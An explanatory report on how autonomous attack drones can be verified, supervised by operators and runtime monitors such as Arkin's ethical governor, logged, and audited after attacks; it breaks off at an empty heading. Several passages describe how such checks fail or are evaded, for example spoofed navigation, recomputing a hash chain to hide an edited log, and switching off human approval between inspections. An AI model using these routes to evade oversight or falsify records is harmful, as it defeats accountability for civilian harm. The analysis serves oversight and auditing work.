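Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a program meets a stated requirement in every case, including cases nobody has tested. Suppose a small program controls whether the drone may fire. It tracks whether the target is inside the permitted area, whether time remains, whether an operator has sent a recall order, and how many attacks remain, from zero to three. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 possible states. A model checker can check every state and every step between them to confirm that the drone never fires outside the area, after the time limit, after a recall or a fourth time.

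Nobody can test a camera classifier on every possible image. Even for greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. Engineers can prove some narrower properties of a network, such as that no brightness change below a certain size alters its label for a particular picture, but they can't prove that the label is right, because no formula defines what a launcher looks like.

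| Check | What engineers can prove | What they can only estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary enforced by position | No attack if the target's calculated position is outside | Whether the calculated position is right |
| Self-deactivation | The software disarms the weapon when its clock reaches the limit | How often the clock, battery or fuse fails |
| Confidence threshold | No attack if the score is below the threshold | How many non-targets score above it |
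| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | No attack on an input that the detector rejects | How many unfamiliar inputs it accepts |
| Simple monitor | The monitor applies its rules correctly, and a veto always blocks the attack | Whether the information it receives is true |
| Recall link | The weapon obeys a genuine order that it receives in time | Whether the order arrives |

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) illustrates the difference with a robot that tries to keep a person from harm. One property requires that the robot choose an action that lands it in a hole only if every alternative would have put the robot in the hole, put the human in it, or made the human collide with something. Proving this shows that the robot chooses properly among the outcomes it predicts, but not that it correctly predicts where the person will walk.

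### Boundaries and self-deactivation

The weapon enforces a boundary by comparing the target's position with a stored map of the permitted area. It has to use the target's position rather than its own, because a drone just inside the line can fire across it. Engineers can allow for ordinary navigation errors by adding a margin. If errors have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 metres, a target that seems to be 30 metres inside the line has about a 0.1% chance of being outside it. But an enemy who transmits false satellite signals could shift the calculated position by kilometres. A second navigation method, such as matching the ground below to stored pictures, can reveal the discrepancy if the enemy hasn't disrupted that too.

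Self-deactivation protects people who arrive after the mission. The 1996 landmine protocol sets numerical standards for it, which is rare in the law of war. No more than 10% of anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail up to 1% of the time and still meet that limit. By the earlier formula, supporting the one-in-1,000 figure would take tests of 2,995 mines without a failure, which is feasible for a cheap munition. A good backup needs no software. If the fuse can't fire without electricity, the weapon can no longer attack once its battery runs down, although the explosive remains dangerous to anyone who handles it.

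### A strict confidence threshold

Suppose a drone's search area contains 100 targets and 9,900 other objects. With a strict threshold, the drone attacks 60 of the targets and 10 of the other objects. Its false alarm rate is 0.1%, its precision is 86%, and it does not attack the other 40 targets.

Suppose that distribution shift raises the false alarm rate to 1%. The drone then attacks about 99 non-targets. Even if it still attacks 60 targets, its precision falls to 38%. More tests in the original conditions would not have revealed this increase. If the encounters were independent, ten errors among 9,900 objects give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.19%, well below 1%.

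Old intelligence also lowers precision when the area holds fewer targets than the commander expects. If half the targets drive away before the drone arrives, it attacks 30 targets and 10 other objects, a precision of 75%.

Designers could have the drone send doubtful cases to a person instead of abstaining. This would recover some of the 40 missed targets, but it would prevent none of the 99 false engagements, because those objects all scored above the threshold. Limiting the drone to five attacks would do more to reduce the harm. It would then make an average of 0.7 false engagements at the original precision and 3.1 at the lower one.

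### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to catch mistakes that the threshold lets through. In one common method, engineers record the numbers that the network's last layers produce for each training image, and the detector rejects any new image whose numbers are too far from all of these. In another, engineers train several networks separately, and the detector rejects images for which the networks produce conflicting outputs.

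Suppose that 89 of the 99 wrongly attacked objects are a kind of irrigation machine missing from the training data, and the other ten are of familiar types. The detector rejects 80% of the irrigation machines but also 5% of familiar objects, including real targets. The drone then attacks 57 targets and about 27 other objects, so its precision recovers from 38% to 68%. If the detector rejects only 30% of the machines, precision reaches 44%.

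Testers can't know in advance which of these results they will get, because they choose the unfamiliar objects for the test and the battlefield will contain others. Detectors also fail in surprising ways. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues at DeepMind trained image models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to the kind of photographs they were trained on. Enemy decoys add to the difficulty because they are designed to look familiar.

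A detector that works well can also make the weapon useless. If it rejects every image in the first snow of winter, the drone won't attack anything, and commanders may want to switch the detector off. If they did, an approval that assumed the detector was running would no longer apply.

### A monitor with a veto, and Arkin's ethical governor

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks each attack the weapon proposes and can veto it. Unlike the classifier, it is small enough for engineers to verify formally. It might block any attack within 200 metres of a listed hospital. It might also block an attack on a supposed launcher if a laser measures the object at 5 metres long, when such launchers are normally 12 metres. The laser measurement is useful because it doesn't come from the camera network and may not share its errors, but a 12-metre logging lorry would still pass.

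Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who argued that robots might behave more lawfully than soldiers, designed an early version of such a check in the late 2000s. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) reports that Arkin's group is generally credited with the first working example of ethical machine reasoning.

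The governor sat between the software that proposed an attack and the weapon itself, and worked in several steps:

1. It turned sensor data into statements such as "the target has been identified" and "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It compared these with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If both of those statements were true, for instance, a prohibition applied and the attack stopped.
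3. It then looked for a rule that positively required the attack, and stopped the attack if there was none.
4. If the attack was still allowed, the governor compared weapons and firing positions to find the least destructive combination that would work. It stopped the attack if every combination would do too much damage for the importance of the target.

Arkin's group built a prototype in a simulator. Two strengths of the design were that the robot held fire unless every condition was met and that nobody could change the laws-of-war rules without two-key permission.

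The main weakness of Arkin's governor is in its first step, classifying the situation. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone could ensure that the robot does this correctly, since it must do so before it can apply any rule. Arkin acknowledged assuming that accurate identification would become possible. In the threshold example, his governor would receive the statement "the target has been identified" for all 99 non-targets, and it could apply its rules correctly and still permit an attack on a tractor.

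A second difficulty is judging whether a response is proportional. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), no known ethical governor could make the inferences this requires. Arkin's fourth step can rank options by the damage they would do, but a person has to supply the value of the military advantage and decide how much damage is too much.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes a more general argument, using variations on the trolley problem (a thought experiment about whom to save) in which an autonomous device provably cannot meet the standards its supporters claim for it. The simplest cases involve contradictory goals. Arkin's governor avoids some contradictions because a prohibition always overrides a duty to attack, so the robot holds fire when the two conflict. This is usually safe for a drone over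 farmland, but if a ship's gun holds fire against an incoming missile, the crew may die. A sailor would face the same dilemma, so the argument weakens promises of perfect compliance more than it supports human approval.

Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the Department of Defense would use his design. He later adapted it to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. For weapons, its most practical use would be to enforce limits that people can state exactly, such as a boundary or a maximum number of attacks.

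### How many weapons can one person supervise?

A person with a recall link can stop an attack that every internal check has allowed, if there is time. Suppose a drone sends its operator an alert when it is 1,000 metres from its target, then dives at 50 metres per second. It hits 20 seconds later. If the video takes one second to reach the operator, a recall order takes one second to reach the drone, and the drone can't turn away in its last three seconds, the operator has 15 seconds to notice the alert, study the picture and decide.

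With several drones, alerts begin to overlap. Suppose each drone selects a target every five minutes on average, at random times, and the operator needs the full 15 seconds for each one. Any alert that arrives while the operator is busy then goes unchecked. A formula that telephone engineers use for busy lines gives the share of unchecked alerts:

unchecked share = *a* / (1 + *a*)

Here *a* is the number of drones multiplied by 0.05, the fraction of the operator's time that each drone would need. The operator fails to check 20% of alerts with five drones, 33% with ten, and 50% with 20. Real attacks would probably cluster, because drones that reach a convoy together select targets at about the same time, and the operator would then miss more alerts.

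Under the field conditions, the drones select 60 targets and 99 other objects. The careful reviewer from the previous section, who rejects 80% of wrong targets and 5% of right ones, would reduce the false engagements to about 20, for a precision of 74%. If the same reviewer supervised ten drones and checked only two-thirds of the alerts, about 46 false engagements would go ahead and precision would be 56%.

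When an operator is too overloaded to check every target, the unchecked targets escape if the weapon has a human in the loop, but the weapon attacks them if the human is only on the loop. An armed force can reduce this danger by limiting how many drones may start an attack at once, so that alerts don't arrive faster than the operator can deal with them.

Supervision also fails if the enemy jams the link. Designers can program the drone to attack only while it keeps receiving a coded signal, and can prove that it stops when the signal does. An enemy with a jammer could then disable every drone in range. If the drone instead keeps attacking after it loses the signal, jamming leaves it unsupervised. Many buyers will prefer the second design because they want a weapon that works under jamming. A reviewer should give such a drone no credit for supervision and judge it by the errors it makes alone.

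## What would an auditor need to reconstruct and judge an attack afterwards?

An auditor needs both the record that the weapon made at the time and separate evidence of what it hit. If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle, even a complete log may show only that it followed its settings exactly. Inspecting the wreck may reveal the mistake, but not who chose those settings.

Suppose the drone that hunts rocket launchers in farmland destroys a vehicle on a track, and its unit reports one launcher destroyed. A week later, a farmer says the drone hit his irrigation machine. The auditor has to find out who is right and, if it is the farmer, whether the fault lay with the classifier, the mission limits or the officer who activated the drone.

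### The record of one attack

| Item in the record | What it lets the auditor decide |
|---|---|
| Pictures and other sensor data from the search and the dive | What the object looked like, and whether people were visible near it |
| Software version, network weights and score threshold | Whether this was the weapon that officials approved |
| Mission limits as loaded, and the target's calculated position | Whether the attack was within the permitted target types, area, duration and number |
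| Scores for the object the drone attacked | Whether it passed the threshold, and how narrowly |
| Pictures and scores for the objects it rejected | How often it was right to hold fire, and how close it came to other mistakes |
| Time stamps from a single clock | The order of events, and how many seconds an operator had |
| Link status, with all messages in both directions | Whether anyone could have stopped the attack, and whether a recall order arrived |
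| Who activated the drone, and what intelligence and test reports they had | Whether activation was reasonable given what that person knew |

The auditor also needs records of the objects the drone rejected, which designers may be tempted to leave out. Without them, the auditor can calculate what share of attacks were false engagements but not the false alarm rate, which also depends on how many harmless objects, such as tractors, the drone correctly left alone. The Patriot figures from 2003 show how much two such measures can differ. Two hours of video at 5 million bits a second take up 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card, so storage is not much of an obstacle.

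States have not agreed on a list like this. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 some participants complained that language on traceability from earlier drafts was missing. In August, the ICRC praised the UN experts' latest draft for requiring traceability and explainability. A general duty of traceability would still leave each state to decide what data its weapons store.

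### Finding out why the classifier chose the target

A network with frozen weights makes the same calculation each time, so an auditor who has the stored picture and the exact version of the software can rerun the decision and should get the same score, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. A different score would suggest that the picture, the weights or the log is wrong. The armed force has to archive every version it has used, because an auditor can't use the current software to explain an attack made with an older version.

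The auditor can then change parts of the picture and see how the score changes. Suppose the irrigation machine scored 0.91 for "launcher". If the score drops to 0.30 when the auditor covers the machine's pipes, but only to 0.90 when the auditor covers the field behind it, the score depended on the pipes rather than the field. The auditor has to do this carefully, because a picture with a grey patch on it is unlike anything in the training data and may get an odd score for that reason alone.

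Many engineers also use heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same map. A map that highlights the pipes may therefore reflect only the outlines in the picture. Even a correct explanation of the score doesn't settle the legal question, which depends on whether the commander should have known that irrigation machines were common in the valley.

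### What hashes and signatures can reveal

An armed force whose weapon killed a farmer has a reason to improve the log afterwards. Engineers can make such changes visible with a hash, a short code that a standard formula computes from a file of any length. A change to a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. In a chained log, each entry's hash also includes the one before it:

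*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone raises the score in entry 40 of a 100-entry log from 0.62 to 0.92, so that the attack appears to have passed the threshold of 0.8, the hashes of that entry and the 60 after it no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could hide the change by recalculating all 61 hashes. To expose this, someone outside the unit has to hold a copy of the original hash of entry 100.

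A digital signature adds evidence about where the log came from. A chip in the drone signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. Someone who edits an entry later can't produce a valid signature for it without the secret key.

Engineers can check that the software is the approved version by hashing the network's millions of weights into one code and comparing it with the code in the approval file. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal register of autonomous systems that would include such a check. Each military system would have an entry tied to its model's state, and an unauthorised learning update could cancel the system's permission to act. They have not yet tested the scheme empirically.

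Log entries can still be false even if they are signed and hashed. If an enemy's false satellite signals make the drone record a position three kilometres from its real one, the chip signs the false position. If the camera was dirty, the log preserves an unclear image. An officer who logs in with a colleague's key creates a valid record under the colleague's name. Hashes also don't reveal events that the software never logged, and someone can delete the last entries in a chain undetected unless each mission finishes with a numbered closing entry. Auditors therefore have to compare the log with sources that the weapon doesn't control, such as weather records, radar tracks from other units and munitions stocks.

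### Gubrud and Altmann's sealed engagement records

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed using hashes to enforce a treaty. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants to ban autonomous weapons. Their treaty would require a person to select each target, with narrow exceptions such as defences against incoming missiles. Inspectors could hardly confirm that a drone's software lacked an autonomous mode, since a single setting might turn one on, so they proposed checking individual attacks afterwards instead.

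The operator's console would record the video shown on the screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. The state would keep this record. The weapon would not work without physical keys carried by both people. A "glass box", whose hardware and software would be open to inspection, would compute a hash of the record and store it with the time of the command. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would periodically collect the hashes.

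A second glass box on the weapon would detect the shot, record the time and receive the console's code over the radio link. If the weapon fired before the command's time stamp, the command can't have caused the shot. If somebody alleged an illegal attack, the state would have to produce its record, and the organisation would check it against the hash. In a later summary, Gubrud and Altmann argued that these records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together be enough to deter violations.

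Dividing custody is the best part of the design, because a state can keep its video secret but can't alter it unnoticed. But the scheme would prove only that someone pressed a button before the weapon fired, so an operator who approved every target after a glance would still leave a flawless record. Gubrud and Altmann also say that a thief who copied the organisation's database would get only gibberish. The time stamps, however, would show how many attacks there were and when, which an enemy might well find useful.

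The same boxes could be used for a weapon that attacks without approval of each target, but they would seal different events. The console would hash the mission limits, the software version and the activation order before launch, and the weapon would hash its pictures and scores. An investigator could then establish that nobody had widened the search area after the farmer complained.

### When the recorder burns with the weapon

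Gubrud and Altmann's second box suits a drone that returns. A munition that dives into its target destroys its recorder, and jamming may already have cut its link. Blycha and colleagues address only the lost link. In their fictional example, a search-and-rescue drone keeps signed records while out of contact and sends them when it reconnects. They leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

The launching unit can keep the activation order, the mission limits, the software version and the officer's name, none of which the munition has to send back. These records are enough to judge many of the human decisions, but the evidence of what the weapon's sensors detected is destroyed with the munition.

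A munition can send a little of its data during its final dive. In 20 seconds, a poor link that carries 10,000 bits a second delivers 25 kilobytes, enough for a small compressed picture of the target with its scores, position and time. The full two hours of video would take about 42 days at that speed, so engineers have to choose in advance what to send. A second drone could film the attack, or the munition could drop a memory unit before it dives, if anyone can get there to retrieve it. For the anti-radar munition over the sea, other receivers may have recorded the same radar signal.

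If jamming blocks all transmissions, a commander could forbid the munition to attack until its last picture has got through. The enemy could then stop the attack with a jammer, the same trade-off as with a recall link. Many armed forces will accept some attacks without pictures, and an auditor should count these as unknown rather than correct. Attacks without pictures are unlikely to resemble the others, because jamming also disturbs navigation and prevents operators from intervening.

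### What did the weapon hit?

Even a complete record may contain no independent evidence of what the drone hit. If the drone destroyed the vehicle and nobody can reach the track, the only surviving description of the target may be the drone's own label, "launcher, 0.91". An armed force that scores its attacks by those labels will record every one as a hit on a launcher, even when the drone misidentified the target. If developers then train the next version on the mislabelled pictures, it will learn to classify irrigation machines as launchers.

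One of investigators' main sources of independent evidence is the battle damage assessment, which armed forces make, usually from aerial video or satellite images, to decide whether to strike again. These assessments are quick and cover places that troops can't enter. But the analysts look mainly for damage to the target, can't see who was inside a building, and often begin with the same belief about the target as the attackers.

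Open-source investigators compare phone videos, satellite pictures, obituaries and local news. The British group Airwars has used this method for years to record civilian deaths from air strikes. Such work can reveal an attack that the armed force never examined, and others can repeat it because the sources are public. It works badly where few people have phones or an armed group controls what they post. Outsiders also can't see what the weapon's operators knew.

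On a site visit, investigators can measure the wreck, look for launch tubes or a chassis number, and talk to the farmer and the local hospital. This is the most direct way to settle what the vehicle was. It is also slow and dangerous, and after a few months someone may have sold the wreck for scrap. Witnesses may be afraid of whoever controls the area. A visit is less likely to settle whether a dead man had been fighting, because his body doesn't show it.

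A strike in Kabul in August 2021 shows how wrong an assessment from the air can be. An American drone crew followed a white car for about eight hours before the attack. Officials cited a second explosion as a sign that the car had carried a bomb. Reporters who went to the scene found that the driver was an aid worker who had been loading water containers. The people who chose the target had watched hours of video without realizing their mistake. Within three weeks, the Pentagon admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

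Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (The New York Times Magazine, 2017). They found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Their systematic count covered only three areas, so the ratio may not hold for the whole war. In 2020 Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict examined 228 American investigations of civilian harm and found that only 16% included a site visit. No comparable figures exist for autonomous weapons, but an auditor who rarely visited the sites of attacks would probably miss many of their mistakes too.

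### What became of the American offices

The United States had begun to set up offices and records for this work. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to reduce and investigate civilian harm. It set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress then required by law, and started building a database with a standard report on each incident.

In May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025. That month, the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed eliminating the centre or cutting it sharply. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but the programme had largely stopped. Its steering committee had not met since December 2024, many of its staff had left, and the Army had stopped paying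 for the database, which was due to come into use on 1 October 2025. In May 2025, the department had asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre.

The plan called for standard terms for how certain military staff are about a target. The inspector general concluded that the Joint Staff's work on these terms didn't meet the plan's intent, but the Joint Staff disagreed. Without a common scale, two officers can both write "probable launcher" and mean different degrees of certainty, and an auditor can't compare either officer's judgment with a classifier score of 0.91.

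The inspector general recommended a plan to comply with the law, but the policy chief didn't accept that he needed one. Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026) reported that the Democrat Adam Smith told the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, at a House hearing that he was breaking the law. Driscoll replied that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Just Security notes doubts about the political independence of the inspector general's office, because of the new inspector general's actions and earlier affiliation with the Trump administration. Such ties would be more likely to make a report less critical than more critical, and a former head of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept (2026) that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash".

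The centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and the team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, shrank from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which relays Turse's (2026) reporting in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. The centre's remaining staff may not investigate the strike on the school in Minab. When Airwars tried to submit evidence of deaths to Southern Command, it replied that it had no infrastructure to handle such reports.

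Military staff now use Maven and another AI tool to assess where civilians are. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a defence official called Maven a "better layer of protection". Software can search more images than nine people can, but if the program that proposes a target also judges whether civilians are near it, one error can make both judgments wrong, and an auditor cannot use either one to check the other.

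The Pentagon still publishes an annual count of civilian deaths. It acknowledged 153 for 2025, not counting its strikes on boats, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). A department with fewer investigators will tend to confirm fewer deaths, so a lower figure in a later year wouldn't prove that its weapons had improved. The Intercept reported that the commander of the war in Iran said in May 2026 that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The unfinished database could have helped to corroborate them.

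The Pentagon may restore part of its civilian-protection programme, according to an August report by Rose and Allam (2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*). But in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of the civilian-protection group it had helped to found, according to Allam and Rose (2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

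### Auditing a sample of attacks

Even a well-staffed office couldn't visit every site. If the drones have made 1,000 attacks and 20 were false engagements, an auditor might draw 100 attacks at random and investigate those thoroughly. The chance that all 20 mistakes fall outside the sample is

(900/1,000) × (899/999) × … × (881/981) ≈ 0.12

so the sample contains at least one with a probability of about 88%. To reach 95%, the auditor would need to draw about 140.

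This assumes that the auditor recognises a false engagement on seeing one. The table shows what happens otherwise.

| Share of false engagements the auditor can recognise | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 100 |
|---|---|
| All | 88% |
| Half | 64% |
| One in five | 33% |
| One in 31 | 6% |

The last row uses Khan and Gopal's ratio for civilian deaths only as an illustration. An auditor with poor evidence learns more by investigating 100 attacks more thoroughly than by taking a quick look at another 100.

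Finding one mistake is much easier than measuring how common mistakes are. If a random sample of 100 cases from 1,000 contains two mistakes, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. If the sample contains none, there could still be as many as 28 among the 1,000.

Auditors are more likely to find mistakes if they sample more heavily where they expect them. Suppose 100 of the attacks took place near villages and account for 15 of the 20 mistakes. An auditor who draws 50 of the village attacks and 50 of the other 900 is almost certain to find at least one mistake, and should find seven or eight. To estimate the total number of mistakes, the auditor counts each one found in a village attack twice and each of the others 18 times, which corrects for the uneven sample.

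The auditor, not the unit, has to draw the sample of attacks from a complete list. The auditor can check the list against the munitions store. If a unit received 1,050 drones and has 20 left but can produce only 1,000 attack records, 30 drones are unaccounted for. Some may have crashed, and the unit should be able to say which. If the auditor can't reach a sampled site, the auditor should record it as unknown in the results, because replacing it with a site that is easier to reach would over-represent quiet areas near friendly troops.

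### When to suspend the weapon

An auditor's finding is of little use if the people who fielded the weapon can ignore it, as the Pentagon's policy chief could. When officials approve a weapon, they could set the consequences of such a finding and require a signed explanation from anyone who overrides those consequences.

| What the audit finds | Reasonable first response |
|---|---|
| Software or a threshold that nobody approved | Ground every drone that has it |
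| An attack outside the permitted area or time | Ground the whole type until engineers find the cause |
| A high score for a civilian lookalike | Bar use where that lookalike is common, and retest after retraining |
| Mission limits based on an old survey | Stop that unit's missions and retrain its officers |
| Missing records from many attacks | Suspend use until recording works |

Every false engagement should lead to an investigation, but grounding the drone after each one would mean that no weapon may ever err. Officials can instead suspend the drone when false engagements reach a set number. If they approved it on the understanding that 1% of its attacks would be false engagements, 200 audited attacks should contain about two, and they might set the limit at six. A drone with a true rate of 1% would reach six in under 2% of such audits, while one with a true rate of 5% would reach it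 in 94%. After a suspension, any retrained network would need new tests and probably a new review.

Armed forces already accept having aircraft grounded after a crash. The US Army grounded its Apache helicopters in 2026 after a deadly crash in Texas, and Defense One reported in August that the grounding was about to end. But a helicopter crash is obvious and kills the army's own people. If a drone mistakenly destroys an irrigation machine, the army may believe the strike succeeded until someone visits the field.

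### Who is responsible for a false engagement?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using weapons that choose their own targets is unethical because nobody could fairly be blamed for some of their attacks. He starts from the principle that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and a machine that learns may act in ways they couldn't foresee. The commander gave the order but didn't control which target the weapon chose. The weapon can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

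Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic argued for a ban in *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) and made a legal argument about accountability in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Commanders are criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. But a machine has no intentions and can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Victims who sue would often be blocked by the legal immunity of governments and their suppliers. Accountability was still a concern at the UN talks in November, which Stanciuc (2026) reported under the headline *You cannot hold a machine accountable*. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), seven countries had proposed negotiating rules on machines that kill without human control or accountability, but the conference did not agree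 to the proposal.

Defenders of existing law reply that the commander's decision to activate the weapon can be the crime. An officer who sends the drone into a crowded valley, knowing that it confuses irrigation machines with launchers, is responsible for that choice whatever target the drone then selects. Command responsibility also applies as usual to a senior officer who lets subordinates make such choices. Gubrud and Altmann would write this responsibility into their proposed treaty. Commanders and operators could not escape it by pointing to the system's technical limits, and they would have to hold fire if they lacked the information to judge an attack.

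A rule like that makes sure somebody answers for the attack, but it can be unfair. A lieutenant who relied on an approved test report may be blamed for a fault that the developer hid. Blycha and colleagues propose recording which officer approved each mission plan and so set its scope. This record helps to trace a decision but doesn't establish that the officer could have foreseen the result.

States are responsible even without such a finding about an individual. Under article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation if it breaks the rules. This covers the farmer's case even if no individual was at fault, provided the attack violated the law. Nobody would go to prison, and in practice he would need his own government to press the claim or the attacking state to pay voluntarily.

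Sparrow's argument is most persuasive for a weapon that keeps learning after approval and does something no test suggested, and much weaker for a drone with frozen weights and a measured error rate. If officials field the drone expecting 2% of its attacks to be false engagements, and it makes 1,000 attacks, they have accepted about 20 false engagements in advance without knowing which ones. They are responsible for that decision, and the approval file has their names in it. It is less certain that a court could punish them, because war crimes usually require intent or knowledge about a particular attack, and a prosecutor would have only the expected error rate as evidence.

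## Can anyone outside the armed forces verify compliance?

If the law gives them access to secret files, a country's own auditors and legislators can find out whether officials carried out the required reviews and tests. Foreign governments and international inspectors can verify much less. A drone that attacks without approval of each target may look exactly like one that waits for approval, and the evidence that distinguishes them would also help an enemy.

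### Why inspection works poorly here

Arms inspectors have usually looked for things that are hard to hide or change. Until 2020, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on selected missiles under the New START treaty. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can take samples at a factory and test them for traces of nerve agent. Approval of each target leaves no such physical trace. As with the Altius drones, the same aircraft, camera and processor can work with or without an operator's approval, and the difference may be a single software setting.

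Suppose a treaty required human approval of each target, and a state secretly switched the requirement off in 50 of its 1,000 drones. If inspectors arrived without warning and could read the setting on 20 drones chosen at random, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 50. With a day's notice, the state could switch the requirement back on everywhere, and the inspectors would find nothing. The state could then switch the requirement off in all 1,000 drones an hour after the inspectors left.

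Inspectors could also ask for the source code and the network's weights. They might find an autonomous mode in the code, but a weapon may have one for a lawful purpose, such as stopping incoming missiles. The weights are millions of numbers, and nobody can work out a false alarm rate by reading them. To measure that rate, inspectors would have to run the network on test pictures, either their own or the state's.

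Granting any of these requests would expose military secrets. An enemy with a copy of the network could test thousands of camouflage patterns on a computer and paint its launchers with the one that gets the lowest score. The test pictures would show which enemy vehicles the state has photographed, from what angle and how sharply. Even a one-line result can help an enemy. An enemy that learns a drone passed its tests in farmland but not in snow can move its launchers when there is snow on the ground.

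Even inspectors with full access to the weapon would miss much of what makes an attack lawful. They cannot tell from examining a drone in a depot whether a commander will survey the target area before launching it.

### What each kind of check would prove

| Check | What it could prove | What it would reveal, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the legislature | How many weapons officials approved, exempted or excused from review | Names and numbers of weapons, to committee members and their cleared staff |
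| Inspectors general and audit offices | Whether the reviews and tests took place, and whether the files support the approvals | Whole classified files, to cleared officials of the same state |
| Accredited test centre | The error rate of one software version in the conditions tested | The weapon's weaknesses, to the centre's staff |
| Exchange of review practice | That a state has a procedure, and how it reasons about an example | Very little about real weapons |
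| Challenge inspection of sealed records | Whether the record of a disputed attack is unaltered, and what settings and orders it contains | Video and timing of that attack, to foreign inspectors |

**Legislatures** can withhold money, which no other body in the table can do. The American defence committees already receive reports on approvals and waivers. But a committee that knows a weapon was approved, or that its review was waived, still doesn't know whether the weapon can distinguish a launcher from a tractor. A more useful report would give, for each weapon, the highest error rate consistent with its test results, the test conditions and the number of trials. The department writes these reports, so the committees need someone else to check them.

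**Inspectors general and audit offices** can compare a report with the files and look for exemptions that officials never recorded. An American inspector general works inside the department, and the secretary of defense may stop an audit that touches sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then explain why to Congress. GAO is more independent because it works for Congress and its head serves a fixed 15-year term. Both can publish findings while keeping the details in a classified annex. Neither can force the department to act. For example, the policy chief rejected the inspector general's recommendation on civilian harm. Foreign governments also have little reason to accept a state's audit of itself.

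**An accredited test centre** would test the weapon itself rather than review documents about it. It could keep its test images and range trials secret, so that developers couldn't train on them, and publish only whether the weapon passed. It would have to count failed attempts, since a manufacturer who keeps submitting new versions may eventually get a bad one through by luck. It would also need to record the hash of the software version it tested.

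Governments already share the testing of secure computer products under an arrangement called the Common Criteria. Licensed laboratories test the products, and about 30 states accept one another's certificates, but only for the lower levels of assurance. A shared testing centre for weapons is therefore most realistic among close allies who buy the same drone and already exchange secrets, since rivals would reveal their weapons' weaknesses to each other.

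**Exchanges of review practice** are the easiest for states to join because they don't have to discuss any weapon they own. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the UN research institute UNIDIR scheduled four workshops during the experts' final session, in which delegates would work through fictional uses of autonomous weapons and the legal questions they raise. If two states' lawyers reach opposite conclusions about the same fictional drone, they learn that they read the law differently. But a government that gives excellent answers in a workshop may still rush the reviews of its own weapons.

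A state can demand a **challenge inspection** when it suspects another of breaking the rules. For an autonomous weapon, inspectors could ask for the record of one attack and compare it with a code that outsiders have held since the day of the attack. This check reveals far less than access to the weapon's software would, and the accused state can't prepare a better record after the complaint arrives. The check works only if the weapon recorded the attack and the record survived.

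The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but in its first 25 years no member requested one. A request is a public accusation, and governments may fear that the accused will retaliate with its own request. Inspections of weapons in current use could also be abused, because an enemy could file complaints just to see fresh video from the drones attacking it. The chemical convention lets three-quarters of its executive council stop an abusive request. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also delay access for some months. By then the video would be less useful to an enemy, but the wreck might be gone.

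### What the UN experts agreed in September

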